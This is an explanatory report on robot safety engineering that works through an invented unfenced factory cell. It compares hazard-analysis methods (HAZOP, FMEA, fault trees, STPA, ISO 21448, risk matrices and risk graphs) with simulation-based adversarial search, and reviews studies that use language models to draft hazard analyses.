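# Combining hazard analysis with learned adversarial testing for safety-critical robots

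## Hazards, risk and adversarial tests: the basic ideas

Before a machine goes into service, engineers use hazard analysis to work out how it could hurt someone and how serious each danger is. Learned adversarial testing, a newer method from computer science, uses a search algorithm or a machine-learning system to control the people, objects or disturbances in a simulation and look for a way to make the machine fail. Engineers can use either method alone, or combine them by using the analysis to decide which failures matter and the search to look for ways those failures could happen. Safety-critical robots are robots whose mistakes can injure people. They include factory arms, drones, automated vehicles and, more recently, robots that run on large neural networks.

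### A robot arm and two ways to reach it

The running example is an invented factory cell where a robot arm works without a fence. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, which comes to rest 0.5 s after the scanner detects a person. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that half second, so the arm stops in time only if the person has to cross at least 0.8 m of monitored floor before coming within its reach. The front of the cell has 1.0 m of monitored floor, but the side has only 0.5 m, so a person walking in from the side can come within reach while the arm is still moving.

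| Approach | Monitored floor | Time to cross at 1.6 m/s | Arm when the person arrives | Fastest approach the cell can cope with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | 1.0 m | 0.63 s | At rest for 0.13 s | 2.0 m/s |
| Side | 0.5 m | 0.31 s | Moving for another 0.19 s | 1.0 m/s |

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices on machines. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance note from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a mixed-reality test with twenty people that confirmed it. ISO (2010) explicitly left running, jumping and falling out of that year's edition, so the front approach is safe only for people who walk. A jogger at 2.5 m/s would reach the arm before it stopped, even from the front.

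The cell also models the person as a point with no arms. Real rules multiply speed by stopping time, then add supplements for reach and measurement error. DGUV adds 0.39 m for a forearm that passes through the zone undetected, 0.85 m for a whole arm, and up to 1.2 m for someone who leans over a horizontal zone. Even with the smallest supplements in the note, a 0.5 s stop needs about 1.29 m, so the front approach is not suitable for a factory floor.

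### Harm, hazard and risk

In an early standard on risk assessment for machines, ISO (1999) defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. In the cell, the harm is a blow from the arm or a hand crushed against a bench.

Engineers define a hazard in two ways. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines it as a "potential source of harm", and the European Union's Machinery Regulation uses nearly the same wording. A robot's moving arm is a hazard under this definition, whether or not anyone is near it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) instead defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The hazard is then "the arm is moving while a person is within its reach", which machine-safety engineers would call a hazardous situation. The state-based definition suits simulation better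 because a program can check a state at every time step, so this report uses it from here on.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Huck (2024) points out in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* that there is no generally accepted formula for combining the two. Some engineers read a risk level off a table, and others work with probability distributions. In the cell, the risk from the side approach depends on how often people come that way, how fast they walk, and how hard the arm hits, none of which the stopping distance alone determines.

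### Scenarios, simulations and policies

A scenario is a starting situation and the sequence of events that follows it. For example, a worker stands three metres away, the arm swings left, and the worker walks towards the side of the cell. A simulation is a computer model that plays the scenario forward in small time steps, so a program can read positions, speeds and contact forces at each step. To turn the simulation into a test, somebody has to write a safety specification, a rule that returns "true" for a safe state and "false" for an unsafe one. A suitable rule for the cell is that either the arm is at rest or nobody is within its reach.

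In Huck's formulation of the search problem, *M* is the simulation, *s₀* is the starting state and *B* is the set of behaviours available to the simulated person. The task is to find a behaviour *b* in *B* for which the run *M(s₀, b)* contains at least one state that violates the specification. One such run proves that the simulated system is unsafe, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

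*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a loop in which sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns that action into motor commands, and new measurements inform the next choice. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. An engineer can write it by hand, or the robot can learn it. One example of a learned policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

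Reinforcement learning is a way of obtaining a policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward larger. Formally, the aim is the policy that maximises the expected value of

*R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …*

where *Rₖ* is the reward at step *k*. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1; it makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite.

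The same mathematics can describe both the robot and the adversary, the algorithm that chooses what the simulated people or objects do. The robot's policy may come from rewards for finishing work, while the adversary is rewarded for dangerous situations. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), Huck, Christoph Ledermann and Torsten Kröger built a simulated worker whose reward depended on the distance between person and robot and on the speed of the robot's fastest joint.

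A number of this kind is a risk score, which is easy to confuse with risk. The score guides the search but does not measure how often anything happens. A scenario in which a worker sprints backwards into the arm may get the highest score in the run and still pose almost no risk, because workers almost never do this.

### Where the two methods come from

Hazard analysis developed in several industries at once. Chemical engineers devised a procedure in which a team works through a plant's flow diagram pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if, for example, the pressure were too high or the temperature too low. American defence and aerospace programmes wrote safety analysis into contracts. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) defined hazard, hazard severity and hazard probability separately. Machine builders followed with their own standards, and hazard analysis is now a legal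 duty under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them, repeating these steps as necessary. For machines that learn, the assessment must include hazards from the way their behaviour is expected to change after sale.

The *STPA Primer* says that most of the traditional techniques are more than fifty years old, so they predate most of the software in a modern robot. Their designers intended them to find accidents caused by broken parts. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts them with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that also looks for accidents that happen when every part works correctly. The invented cell has this kind of flaw. Its arm hits the worker even though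 the scanner detects them, the brake engages on schedule, and they are walking at a normal pace.

Adversarial testing grew out of falsification, the practice of looking for an input that makes a system break its specification. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes falsification as an optimisation problem over all possible inputs, which researchers have tackled with genetic algorithms, tree search and deep reinforcement learning. One branch, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. These methods treat the system as a black box, so the tester needs its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. This helps when the controller is a neural network, which is hard to interpret. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*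 (2020) distinguishes three tasks, and a method that does well at one may be no use for another: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

Much of this work concerned automated vehicles. For industrial robots, the link to hazard analysis came around 2020, when Huck and colleagues began to treat the analysis as a search. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) starts from the premise that if a workplace has a hazard, some sequence of human actions will provoke it, so an algorithm can look for that sequence. *RL-STPA* (2026) starts instead from hazard analysis. It keeps the first step of STPA, in which people define losses and hazards, but then runs experiments on a trained policy to find out how the losses could occur, and retrains the policy on the findings.

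### Why join them

Hazard analysis currently relies largely on experience. Huck interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry and surveyed 28 more practitioners online. Most used office software such as spreadsheets. About half used commercial risk-assessment packages, which mainly produce documentation and do not identify hazards. Almost all named experience and know-how as the most important factor, and none reported using the newer research methods. Huck concedes that the sample is small but cites other studies that found similar problems.

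Some of the work is best done from experience. Somebody has to decide that a crushed hand matters and a dropped part does not, or that light contact is acceptable up to a certain force on the forearm but not on the face. A search cannot supply these judgements, which must be made before it starts.

Experience is not enough to find hazards that arise from interactions. Huck illustrates this with a simplified example similar to the invented cell. A person moves on a grid, and the robot takes as long to stop as the person takes to move two steps. The direct route crosses two monitored squares, so the robot stops in time. A detour of seven moves crosses only one, and the person arrives while the robot is still working. Huck admits that anyone looking at the grid will spot the flaw quickly. But in a real cell the stopping time varies with the arm's speed and posture, a worker may be able to reach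 around the monitored zone, and the robot's program may have bugs. The number of combinations also grows very fast. The simulated worker in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* had 30 possible actions at each step, which makes 24.3 million different sequences of just five steps. A person will think through perhaps a few dozen of these, while a search can run thousands and concentrate on those that look dangerous.

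The analyst defines which actions the search may try, so the search can find dangerous combinations the analyst did not foresee, but not hazards that require an action the analyst left out. Finding combinations is useful because "walk", "turn" and "reach" are easy to list, while the one fatal order of twenty such actions is hard to predict. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes a simulated cell with two deliberate flaws: a delay between a person's entry and the robot's stop, and a button that lets the person switch the safeguard off. If pressing the button were not among the simulated worker's actions, the search would never expose the second flaw, however long it ran.

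DGUV reports a less artificial example. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed the lower edge of a detection zone to be up to 300 mm above the floor. When researchers asked 43 school pupils aged 14 and over to crawl under a zone at that height, 41 succeeded. A test with a simulated worker who can only walk would not have revealed this gap.

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) explains that the diagrams and formal models of older analyses are too coarse for details such as arm movements and collisions. A detailed simulation captures them, but each run takes longer, and an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. A search that finds nothing may therefore have missed a hazard in the model, and the model may differ from the real robot. In Huck's experiments, guided search exposed hazards much more effectively than random sampling. But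 he had planted the flaws himself, so the result is better evidence that the search is efficient than that it can find hazards an experienced engineer would not expect. Huck recommends the technique as an addition to existing hazard analysis, not a replacement, which seems right on this evidence.

### The order of the work

1. Identify the harms to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Rank the hazards by risk.
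3. Turn each important hazard into a safety specification and a scenario space, meaning all the scenarios that the search may try.
4. Run the search against the simulated robot.
5. Decide which of the failures matter, and estimate how often they would happen.
6. Correct the robot, replay the old failures and search again.

The results can then go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Step 6 runs a new search because a correction can create a new hazard. Suppose the engineers extend the monitored floor at the side of the cell from 0.5 m to 0.8 m. This prevents the collision at walking speed, but it may also push the zone across a path that people use all day, so that the arm keeps stopping for passers-by. DGUV warns that such unwanted stops give workers a reason to tamper with the protective device.

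## Carrying out the hazard analysis

Engineers usually analyse a machine's hazards in the sequence of ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety. They repeat its five stages until the remaining risk is acceptable:

1. Set the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it and how they might misuse it, how much space it needs and how long its parts last.
2. Identify the hazards in every phase of its life, including installation, cleaning and repair.
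3. Estimate the risk of each hazard.
4. Evaluate the estimates, which means deciding which risks are too high.
5. Reduce those risks, first by safer design, then by guards and protective devices, and only then by warnings and instructions.

For the invented robot cell, stage 1 would record that the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, that people walk past at up to 1.6 m/s, and that a cleaner comes in at night. Making the arm lighter and slower would count as safer design, the laser scanner as a protective device, and a yellow line on the floor as a warning.

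The sequence does not specify how to find the hazards in stage 2. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, criticizes robot standards for recommending risk management in general without giving specific guidance on techniques. Several techniques exist, and they differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a deviation, a broken part, an accident or a command.

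### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method chemical engineers use to examine a plant pipe by pipe. The team pairs a quantity such as temperature or flow with a guide word such as "more", "less", "no" or "reverse". Each pairing describes a deviation. For example, "flow" with "reverse" means liquid running backwards through a pipe. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protection exists.

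Guiochet applies the guide words to diagrams of a robot's tasks rather than to pipes. The diagrams show the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task, and the messages that pass between person and robot, such as a pull on a handle. One robot he analysed was MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients to stand up. Standing up has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, which makes 54 deviations. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. The patient may then fall.

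Guiochet's laboratory tried the method on MIRAS and on two mobile factory robots with arms, built in the research projects PHRIENDS and SAPHARI. For each project, one newly trained analyst did most of the analysis, a colleague revised it, and experts on the robot and its setting checked the lists. Each study took less than half a person-month. The table gives the combined number of deviations for task conditions and messages.

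| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations that made sense | Hazards found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHRIENDS | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| MIRAS | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

The middle column varies a lot across the three robots, which Guiochet describes as nearly equal in complexity. Some of the variation must come from the diagrams, but each project also had a different analyst, and he concedes that the success of a HAZOP study depends greatly on the analyst's ability.

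For MIRAS, Guiochet compared the hazards found using guide words with those from a preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which experts list the hazards they can think of. The guide-word analysis included every hazard from the workshop and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The same analyst seems to have taken part in both, so the added hazards are better evidence for the method than the ones also found in the workshop.

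### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the machine. In the cell, one entry would be a worn brake that lengthens the arm's stop from 0.5 s to 0.7 s. A person walking covers 1.12 m in 0.7 s, so the 1.0 m of monitored floor at the front is no longer enough. A variant called FMECA also rates how critical each failure is.

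To draw a fault tree, the engineer starts with the accident and works backwards to the events that could cause it, then to the causes of those events. An OR gate joins events that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins events that must happen together. Suppose the cell has two scanners, and the arm keeps moving only if both miss the person. If each misses one entry in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss one in 1,000,000. But steam from a nearby washing station might blind both scanners at once. If that happens on one entry in 10,000, the combined failure is about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent.

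FMEA cannot find the flaw at the side of the cell, because no part has failed. A fault tree can include it only if the analyst already suspects that the monitored floor is too short.

### STPA, applied to the robot cell

An analyst using STPA first asks which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, and then why a controller might give them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four steps in Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's handbook for the method.

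The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is anything of value that the people with a stake in the system want to protect, from a life to a delivery date. For the cell, the losses could be L1, injury to a person, and L2, damage to the arm or the workpieces. Two hazards lead to L1:

- H1: the arm is moving while a person is within its reach.
- H2: the arm is pressing a person against a fixed object.

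H2 needs its own entry because a stationary arm can still crush a hand. The simple safety rule for the cell requires only that the arm is at rest or that nobody is within its reach, so this state would count as safe.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of the system. The cell's scanner signals to a safety controller whether anyone is on the monitored floor. The safety controller can send the arm's drive a stop command and later release it, and the drive reports the arm's speed. An operator outside the cell can press a reset button after looking to see whether the cell is empty.

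The third step takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The stop command gives one unsafe control action of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The safety controller does not command a stop when a person steps onto the monitored floor. | H1 |
| Given when it does harm | The safety controller commands a stop while the arm is pressing a hand against the bench, and the brakes lock the arm there. | H2 |
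| Too early, too late or out of order | The safety controller commands a stop less than 0.5 s before a person comes within reach. | H1 |
| Too short or too long | The safety controller releases the stop while a person is still within reach. | H1 |

A complete entry includes the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. Without the context, the second entry would make no sense, because stopping a robot is normally the safe thing to do.

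The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control actions could occur. A controller may give an unsafe command because its logic is faulty or its information is wrong. A correct command may also fail to take effect because it does not reach the machine or the machine does not respond as expected.

In the loss scenario for the late stop, a person approaches from the side. The scanner and the controller both react immediately, but the monitored area of floor is too small for the robot to stop in time, so the cause is the layout of the cell.

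For the early release, suppose that the scanner covers the approach to the arm but not the floor beneath it. A worker crosses the monitored floor and kneels at the bench. The scanner reports an empty floor, so the controller releases the stop and the arm swings round. An engineer could prevent this with a constraint that the arm stays at rest until someone outside has confirmed that the cell is empty. But the constraint makes the operator's reset button part of the safety system and adds an unsafe control action for H1, in which the operator presses reset while a colleague is kneeling out of sight.

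The analysis grows quickly with the size of the system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a system with only five components may have 20 control actions. Considering four types of unsafe control action for each gives 80 cases, and considering four kinds of loss scenario for each case gives 320 scenarios. If the controller is a neural network, it has no written logic to inspect in the fourth step, so *RL-STPA* relies on experiments there.

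### Harm without a malfunction

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for accidents in which everything works as designed. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards caused by a gap in the specification, the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, low sun may keep a working camera from picking out a pedestrian.

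In the cell, the triggering condition could be a worker's clothes. Suppose that very dark overalls reflect so little laser light that the scanner detects the wearer 0.3 m late. That leaves only 0.7 m of monitored floor at the front, but a walker covers 0.8 m while the arm stops. The scanner is within its specification, so an FMEA would probably not list this case.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them:

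| | Known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hazardous | Area 1: someone walks in from the front | Area 4: a harmless situation that nobody has thought of |
| Hazardous | Area 2: someone walks in from the side | Area 3: someone walks in wearing dark overalls, before anyone has tried it |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small. Engineers can deal with a scenario in area 2 by changing the robot's design or restricting its use. An adversarial search is most useful for area 3, where they first have to discover the scenario. But nobody can measure area 3 directly, so a search that stops finding new hazards does not prove that the area is empty.

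STPA can supply candidates for both hazardous areas. Lyu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *AV-SLAF*, combined STPA with cause trees, which trace a hazard back through a vehicle's algorithms, and applied the result to automated vehicles in a port. They obtained 84 pairs, each made up of a performance limitation and a triggering condition. Each pair is a hypothesis until it is tested, which engineers can do in simulation by varying the triggering condition and watching the part of the software that has the limitation.

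### A robot that has to touch people

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* describes an analysis of MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is meant for people with little upper-body strength, whom radiographers cannot support by hand because of the radiation. MammoBot could not do this if it had to stay away from people, so the analysts had to examine how and when it touches them.

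The team, from the University of York and the local hospital trust, first set out the procedure in eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. Radiographers, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity contributed. The team then analysed the stages with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems that uses five guide words: omission, commission (doing something uncalled for), early, late and value. For example, they applied "value" to the protective stop and identified a failure in which the stop reaches only some of the motors, so part of the robot keeps moving. Another failure, found by applying "commission" to the patient's release, was that the arms let go while the patient is still leaning on them. Timing problems were most prominent where the patient, radiographer and robot have to coordinate, such as during arm positioning and the X-ray.

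The team applied STPA only to people's actions. They identified 35 unsafe control actions and rated 19 of them as high hazards. For example, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient is still, or a patient might move off before the arms are back in their rest position. The team also identified seven general errors that can occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. Radiographers' errors mostly concerned timing, attention and reading the system's state. Patients' errors came more from discomfort, misunderstanding and difficulty speaking up.

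MammoBot had 19 requirements before the analysis. The team tightened all of them and added eight. SHARD alone prompted 13 of these 27 changes, STPA alone prompted seven, and the two together prompted the other seven. One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Because a quick response to a premature command would be dangerous, the new version has the robot carry out the command only after checks on start-up, posture and the patient's readiness, and the one-second limit starts after those checks.

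The team had assigned technical and procedural faults to SHARD and human actions to STPA beforehand, so the counts cannot be used to compare how much each method finds. The counts show that hazard analysis can substantially change a design before the robot is used on a patient. The team does not yet know whether the changes make the robot safer, because it worked from a model of the procedure and has not done the planned usability studies, simulations and clinical trials.

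### From hazard analysis to simulation: the evasive car

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a procedure that runs from the hazard analysis to the simulations, for a car that swerves or drifts around an obstacle when it can no longer brake in time. They use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the car industry's procedure for identifying and rating hazards, to find the hazardous situations and possible losses, and STPA to find the unsafe control actions. A state machine with six states, from normal driving to the response after a crash, describes how one situation turns into another.

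In the test case, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction. The car's evasive system can fail to swerve, swerve when there is no hazard, swerve too late, or break off too soon or carry on into an unsafe lane. Arab and colleagues then varied the car's speed, the friction of the road and the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the truck if it did nothing. A short calculation gives the point at which braking stops being enough. A car at speed *v* needs a distance of

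*v² / (2μg)*

to stop, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance to the obstacle is *v* times the time to collision, so braking works only if the time to collision is at least

*v / (2μg)*.

At 50 km/h this is 0.7 s on a dry road with *μ* = 1 and 2.4 s on a slippery road with *μ* = 0.3.

Of the study's 1,880 simulations, 1,165 covered speed and time to collision on a dry road. In these, the evasive car avoided the crash in 81% of cases, compared with 45% for braking alone. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. The car could soften the collision but not avoid it in only 22 cases (1.9%), so the outcome at this junction is nearly always either no collision or a hard one.

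Arab and colleagues credit the 1.9% finding to combining methods, and they are right that neither HARA nor STPA alone could have produced it. However, a plain sweep over speed and time to collision would have produced it without either. The percentages also weight every combination equally, however rarely it occurs on real roads.

Their claim of 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions also needs careful interpretation. It holds by construction because the scenarios come from the list of hazards, so a hazard missing from the list does not lower the figure. All 1,880 simulations have a truck in the road, so none can show the car swerving when the road is clear, which is one of the four unsafe control actions in the analysis. The useful part of the proposal is its traceability, which lets an engineer trace any simulated crash to the corresponding unsafe control action and loss.

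### What language models add

Guide words and STPA both require people to fill in hundreds of similar entries, and several groups have given this work to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues built an open-source tool in which engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure, a model proposes the rest, and the engineers review its proposals. To test it, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's braking system as a picture, together with lists of losses and hazards. They asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and annotators familiar with STPA judged the answers:

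| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Two earlier studies had found that at most about half of such output was correct, but the new figures are probably too high. The braking system is an example from the STPA handbook, so the model may have seen the analysis in training. The list of hazards also included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concern those. One describes a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not belong to a particular unsafe control action, but scenarios about unrelated systems don't help an engineer analyse aircraft brakes.

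The tool did better at the simpler task of checking which hazards lead to which losses. On 75 pairs from the handbook, it found every link the handbook gives and some extra ones. The handbook wrongly omits at least one of these extra links, between a bystander's needless exposure to radiation and physical injury.

HARA begins with a list of the machine's functions, but a household robot that takes spoken instructions has no finite list. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an instruction in a setting, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. The program picks out the important elements and looks each one up in a rule base written by experts, which describes a child, for example, as moving suddenly and unpredictably. A language model then combines up to three such factors into a hazard. In the soup example, the robot brakes hard to avoid the child, and the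 soup spills and scalds the child. In a second stage, the program adds the robot's physical limits and the relevant safety standards, and the model writes a requirement, in this case a limit on how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

In this way Chen and colleagues expanded 48 seed scenarios into 365. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored them out of ten. ARGOS averaged 8.2 for exposing rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.7 for the same model with a plain prompt and 6.6 with a prompt to reason through the physics step by step. Three human reviewers also scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed that ARGOS was best, but gave it 7.3, compared with 8.6 from the model judge on the same sample. They also ranked the plain prompt above step-by-step reasoning, the reverse of the model judge's ranking. The step-by-step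 responses tended to be repetitive, and in one case described the risk of slipping six times.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) links generated hazard scenarios to real events, using NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. The analyst names an outcome, such as a declared emergency. A language model proposes contributing factors and writes an account of how they led to the outcome, and the program attaches the most similar real reports for the analyst to check.

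The group compared 12 configurations of three small models. In the one they chose, 13% of the outputs were invalid, for instance because the scenario ended in the wrong outcome. Training the models further on past reports mostly made matters worse, and in one configuration 98% of the outputs were invalid. A hybrid version removed the problem by leaving the choice of factors to an evolutionary algorithm, so that the language model only writes the account. The algorithm favours combinations with a precedent. For *p* causes, the score is

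*δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)*,

where *C(p,k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* of the causes, and *δₖ* is how many of those choices have occurred at least once together with the outcome. Suppose that icing and a failed flight computer have each led to an emergency landing, but never together. The pair then scores 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. The score reflects whether something has happened before, not how often.

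No expert rated these aviation scenarios. Mascia and colleagues measured realism by how closely each one resembled the most similar real report, and they acknowledge that this measure penalizes plausible but new scenarios. Voluntary reports also under-represent catastrophes.

All three groups measured the quality of what the models wrote, but none counted the hazards that the models missed. Omissions are the worse error in a hazard list because a reviewer can't see them, whereas bad entries are quick to strike out. Mascia and colleagues compared every generated scenario with the real reports, and the reverse comparison would show how many real incidents no generated scenario covered. None of the evaluations involved a simulator or a machine, so nobody has checked whether the robot's emergency stop would spill the soup. For now, language models look useful for adding to a list that engineers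 then review, but there is little evidence that they can determine when the list is complete.

### Choosing a method and recording the result

The choice of method depends mostly on what could plausibly go wrong and how far the design has progressed. Guiochet recommends HAZOP for the start of a project and considers FMECA and fault trees more suitable later, when there are parts to analyse.

| Main concern | Suitable method | What the analyst needs |
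| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that wear out or break | FMEA | A list of parts |
| One serious accident with several layers of protection | Fault tree | A detailed design, and failure rates for any numbers |
| Steps of a task that go wrong | HAZOP | A description of the task |
| Software, timing and misunderstandings between people and machine | STPA | A control structure |
| Sensors or algorithms that fall short without failing | ISO 21448 | The intended conditions of use |

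Few robots fit into a single row. For the cell, a reasonable minimum would be STPA for the whole system and an FMEA of the scanner and the brake.

A reader can often recognise a poor analysis without knowing the machine. If every hazard is a broken part, the analyst has probably ignored software and people. If the only people in it are trained and attentive, it omits visitors and tired night-shift workers. Guiochet warns against vague boundaries, too much detail, and lists that mix causes with consequences, so that "sensor fault" and "patient falls" both appear as hazards. He also has analysts list their assumptions for experts to confirm, and an analysis without this list is hard to check. The date also matters because, as the MammoBot team notes, an analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design that the analysts studied.

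An adversarial search needs more precision than a human reader does. "Risk of collision" may be enough for a meeting, but a program needs quantities it can measure and a list of things it may change. For the late stop in the robot cell, a usable record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | Injury to a person |
| Hazard | The arm's speed is above zero while any part of a person is within its reach |
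| Unsafe control action | The safety controller commands a stop less than 0.5 s before the person comes within reach |
| Who can act, and how | One worker, who can walk, run, turn, crouch and reach out |
| What can vary | Direction and speed of approach; position and speed of the arm when the person enters |
| Assumptions | The arm stops within 0.5 s; the scanner detects everyone at the edge of the monitored floor |

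Analysts are most likely to leave out the last three rows, because a human reader fills them in from common sense. If the record mentions only walking, whoever builds the simulation will probably simulate only a walking worker, and the search will miss cases where the worker jogs.

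## Ranking hazards with risk matrices and risk graphs

A hazard analysis of even a small robot cell can list dozens of hazards, and there isn't enough computing time to search equally hard for failures related to each one. Engineers therefore rate the hazards first, often with a risk matrix or a decision tree known as a risk graph. Both methods turn a few rough judgements into a risk level and can rank hazards in the wrong order.

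### Building and reading a risk matrix

To build a risk matrix, engineers define a few classes of likelihood and a few of severity, then assign a risk level to each pairing. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) reprints the levels below from MIL-STD-882E, a later edition of the American military standard. The class names also come from the standard, but the numbers are invented for the robot cell, with likelihood in events per year and severity in working days lost per event.

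| Likelihood | Catastrophic (over 1,000 days) | Critical (100–1,000) | Marginal (10–100) | Negligible (under 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent (over 1 a year) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.1–1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.01–0.1) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.001–0.01) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 0.001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

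A person might walk into the cell from the side, where the monitored floor is too short. If this happens twice a month and the moving arm hits the person on one visit in 50, there are 24/50 = 0.48 collisions a year, which is "probable". If the typical injury is a crushed hand that causes 200 lost working days, the severity is "critical" and the risk level is High.

A colleague who believes people nearly always use the front might expect one side entry in four years. The likelihood is then 0.25/50 = 0.005 a year, or "remote", and the level drops to Medium. The two engineers agree about the arm, the floor and the injury. They disagree only about how often people enter from the side, which neither has measured.

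### The risk graph for machine controls

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, includes a risk graph. An engineer answers three questions, each with two possible answers, and the graph gives a required performance level from a to e. This level specifies how reliable a safety function, such as the cell's protective stop, must be. Level d, for example, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

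IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how to choose the answers:

- **Severity.** S1 is an injury that normally heals, and S2 is an irreversible injury or death.
- **Exposure.** F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more often than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise the answer is F1.
- **Avoidance.** P1 means that a person can escape under certain conditions, and P2 that escape is scarcely possible.

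| Severity and exposure | P1 | P2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1, F1 | a | b |
| S1, F2 | b | c |
| S2, F1 | c | d |
| S2, F2 | d | e |

For the side approach, a crushed hand may never recover fully, so the severity is S2. Two entries a month put the frequency of exposure at F1. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists five factors for judging avoidance. Any one of three is enough for P2: the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or the person cannot perceive it. The cell's arm moves fast, so avoidance is rated P2 and the required performance level is d. If a worker fetched parts from that side every ten minutes, the required level would be e.

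Engineers using the 2023 edition normally assume that the hazardous event will occur. If they can justify a low probability in writing, they may go down one level. IFA accepts a good accident record on comparable machines as a justification, but the new machine's level must not fall below theirs, because their protective equipment may be the reason for the good record.

The risk graph cannot reveal the flaw in the cell. Engineers rate the hazard as if the stop function did not exist, so they give the same answers for the front and the side if people use them equally often. They could then buy a scanner and a controller that meet level e, and the arm would still hit someone walking in from the side.

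### Integrity levels for vehicles

Car makers use a similar scheme from ISO 26262, the standard for failures of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. They rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure to the driving situation from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The three ratings determine either an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements, or QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

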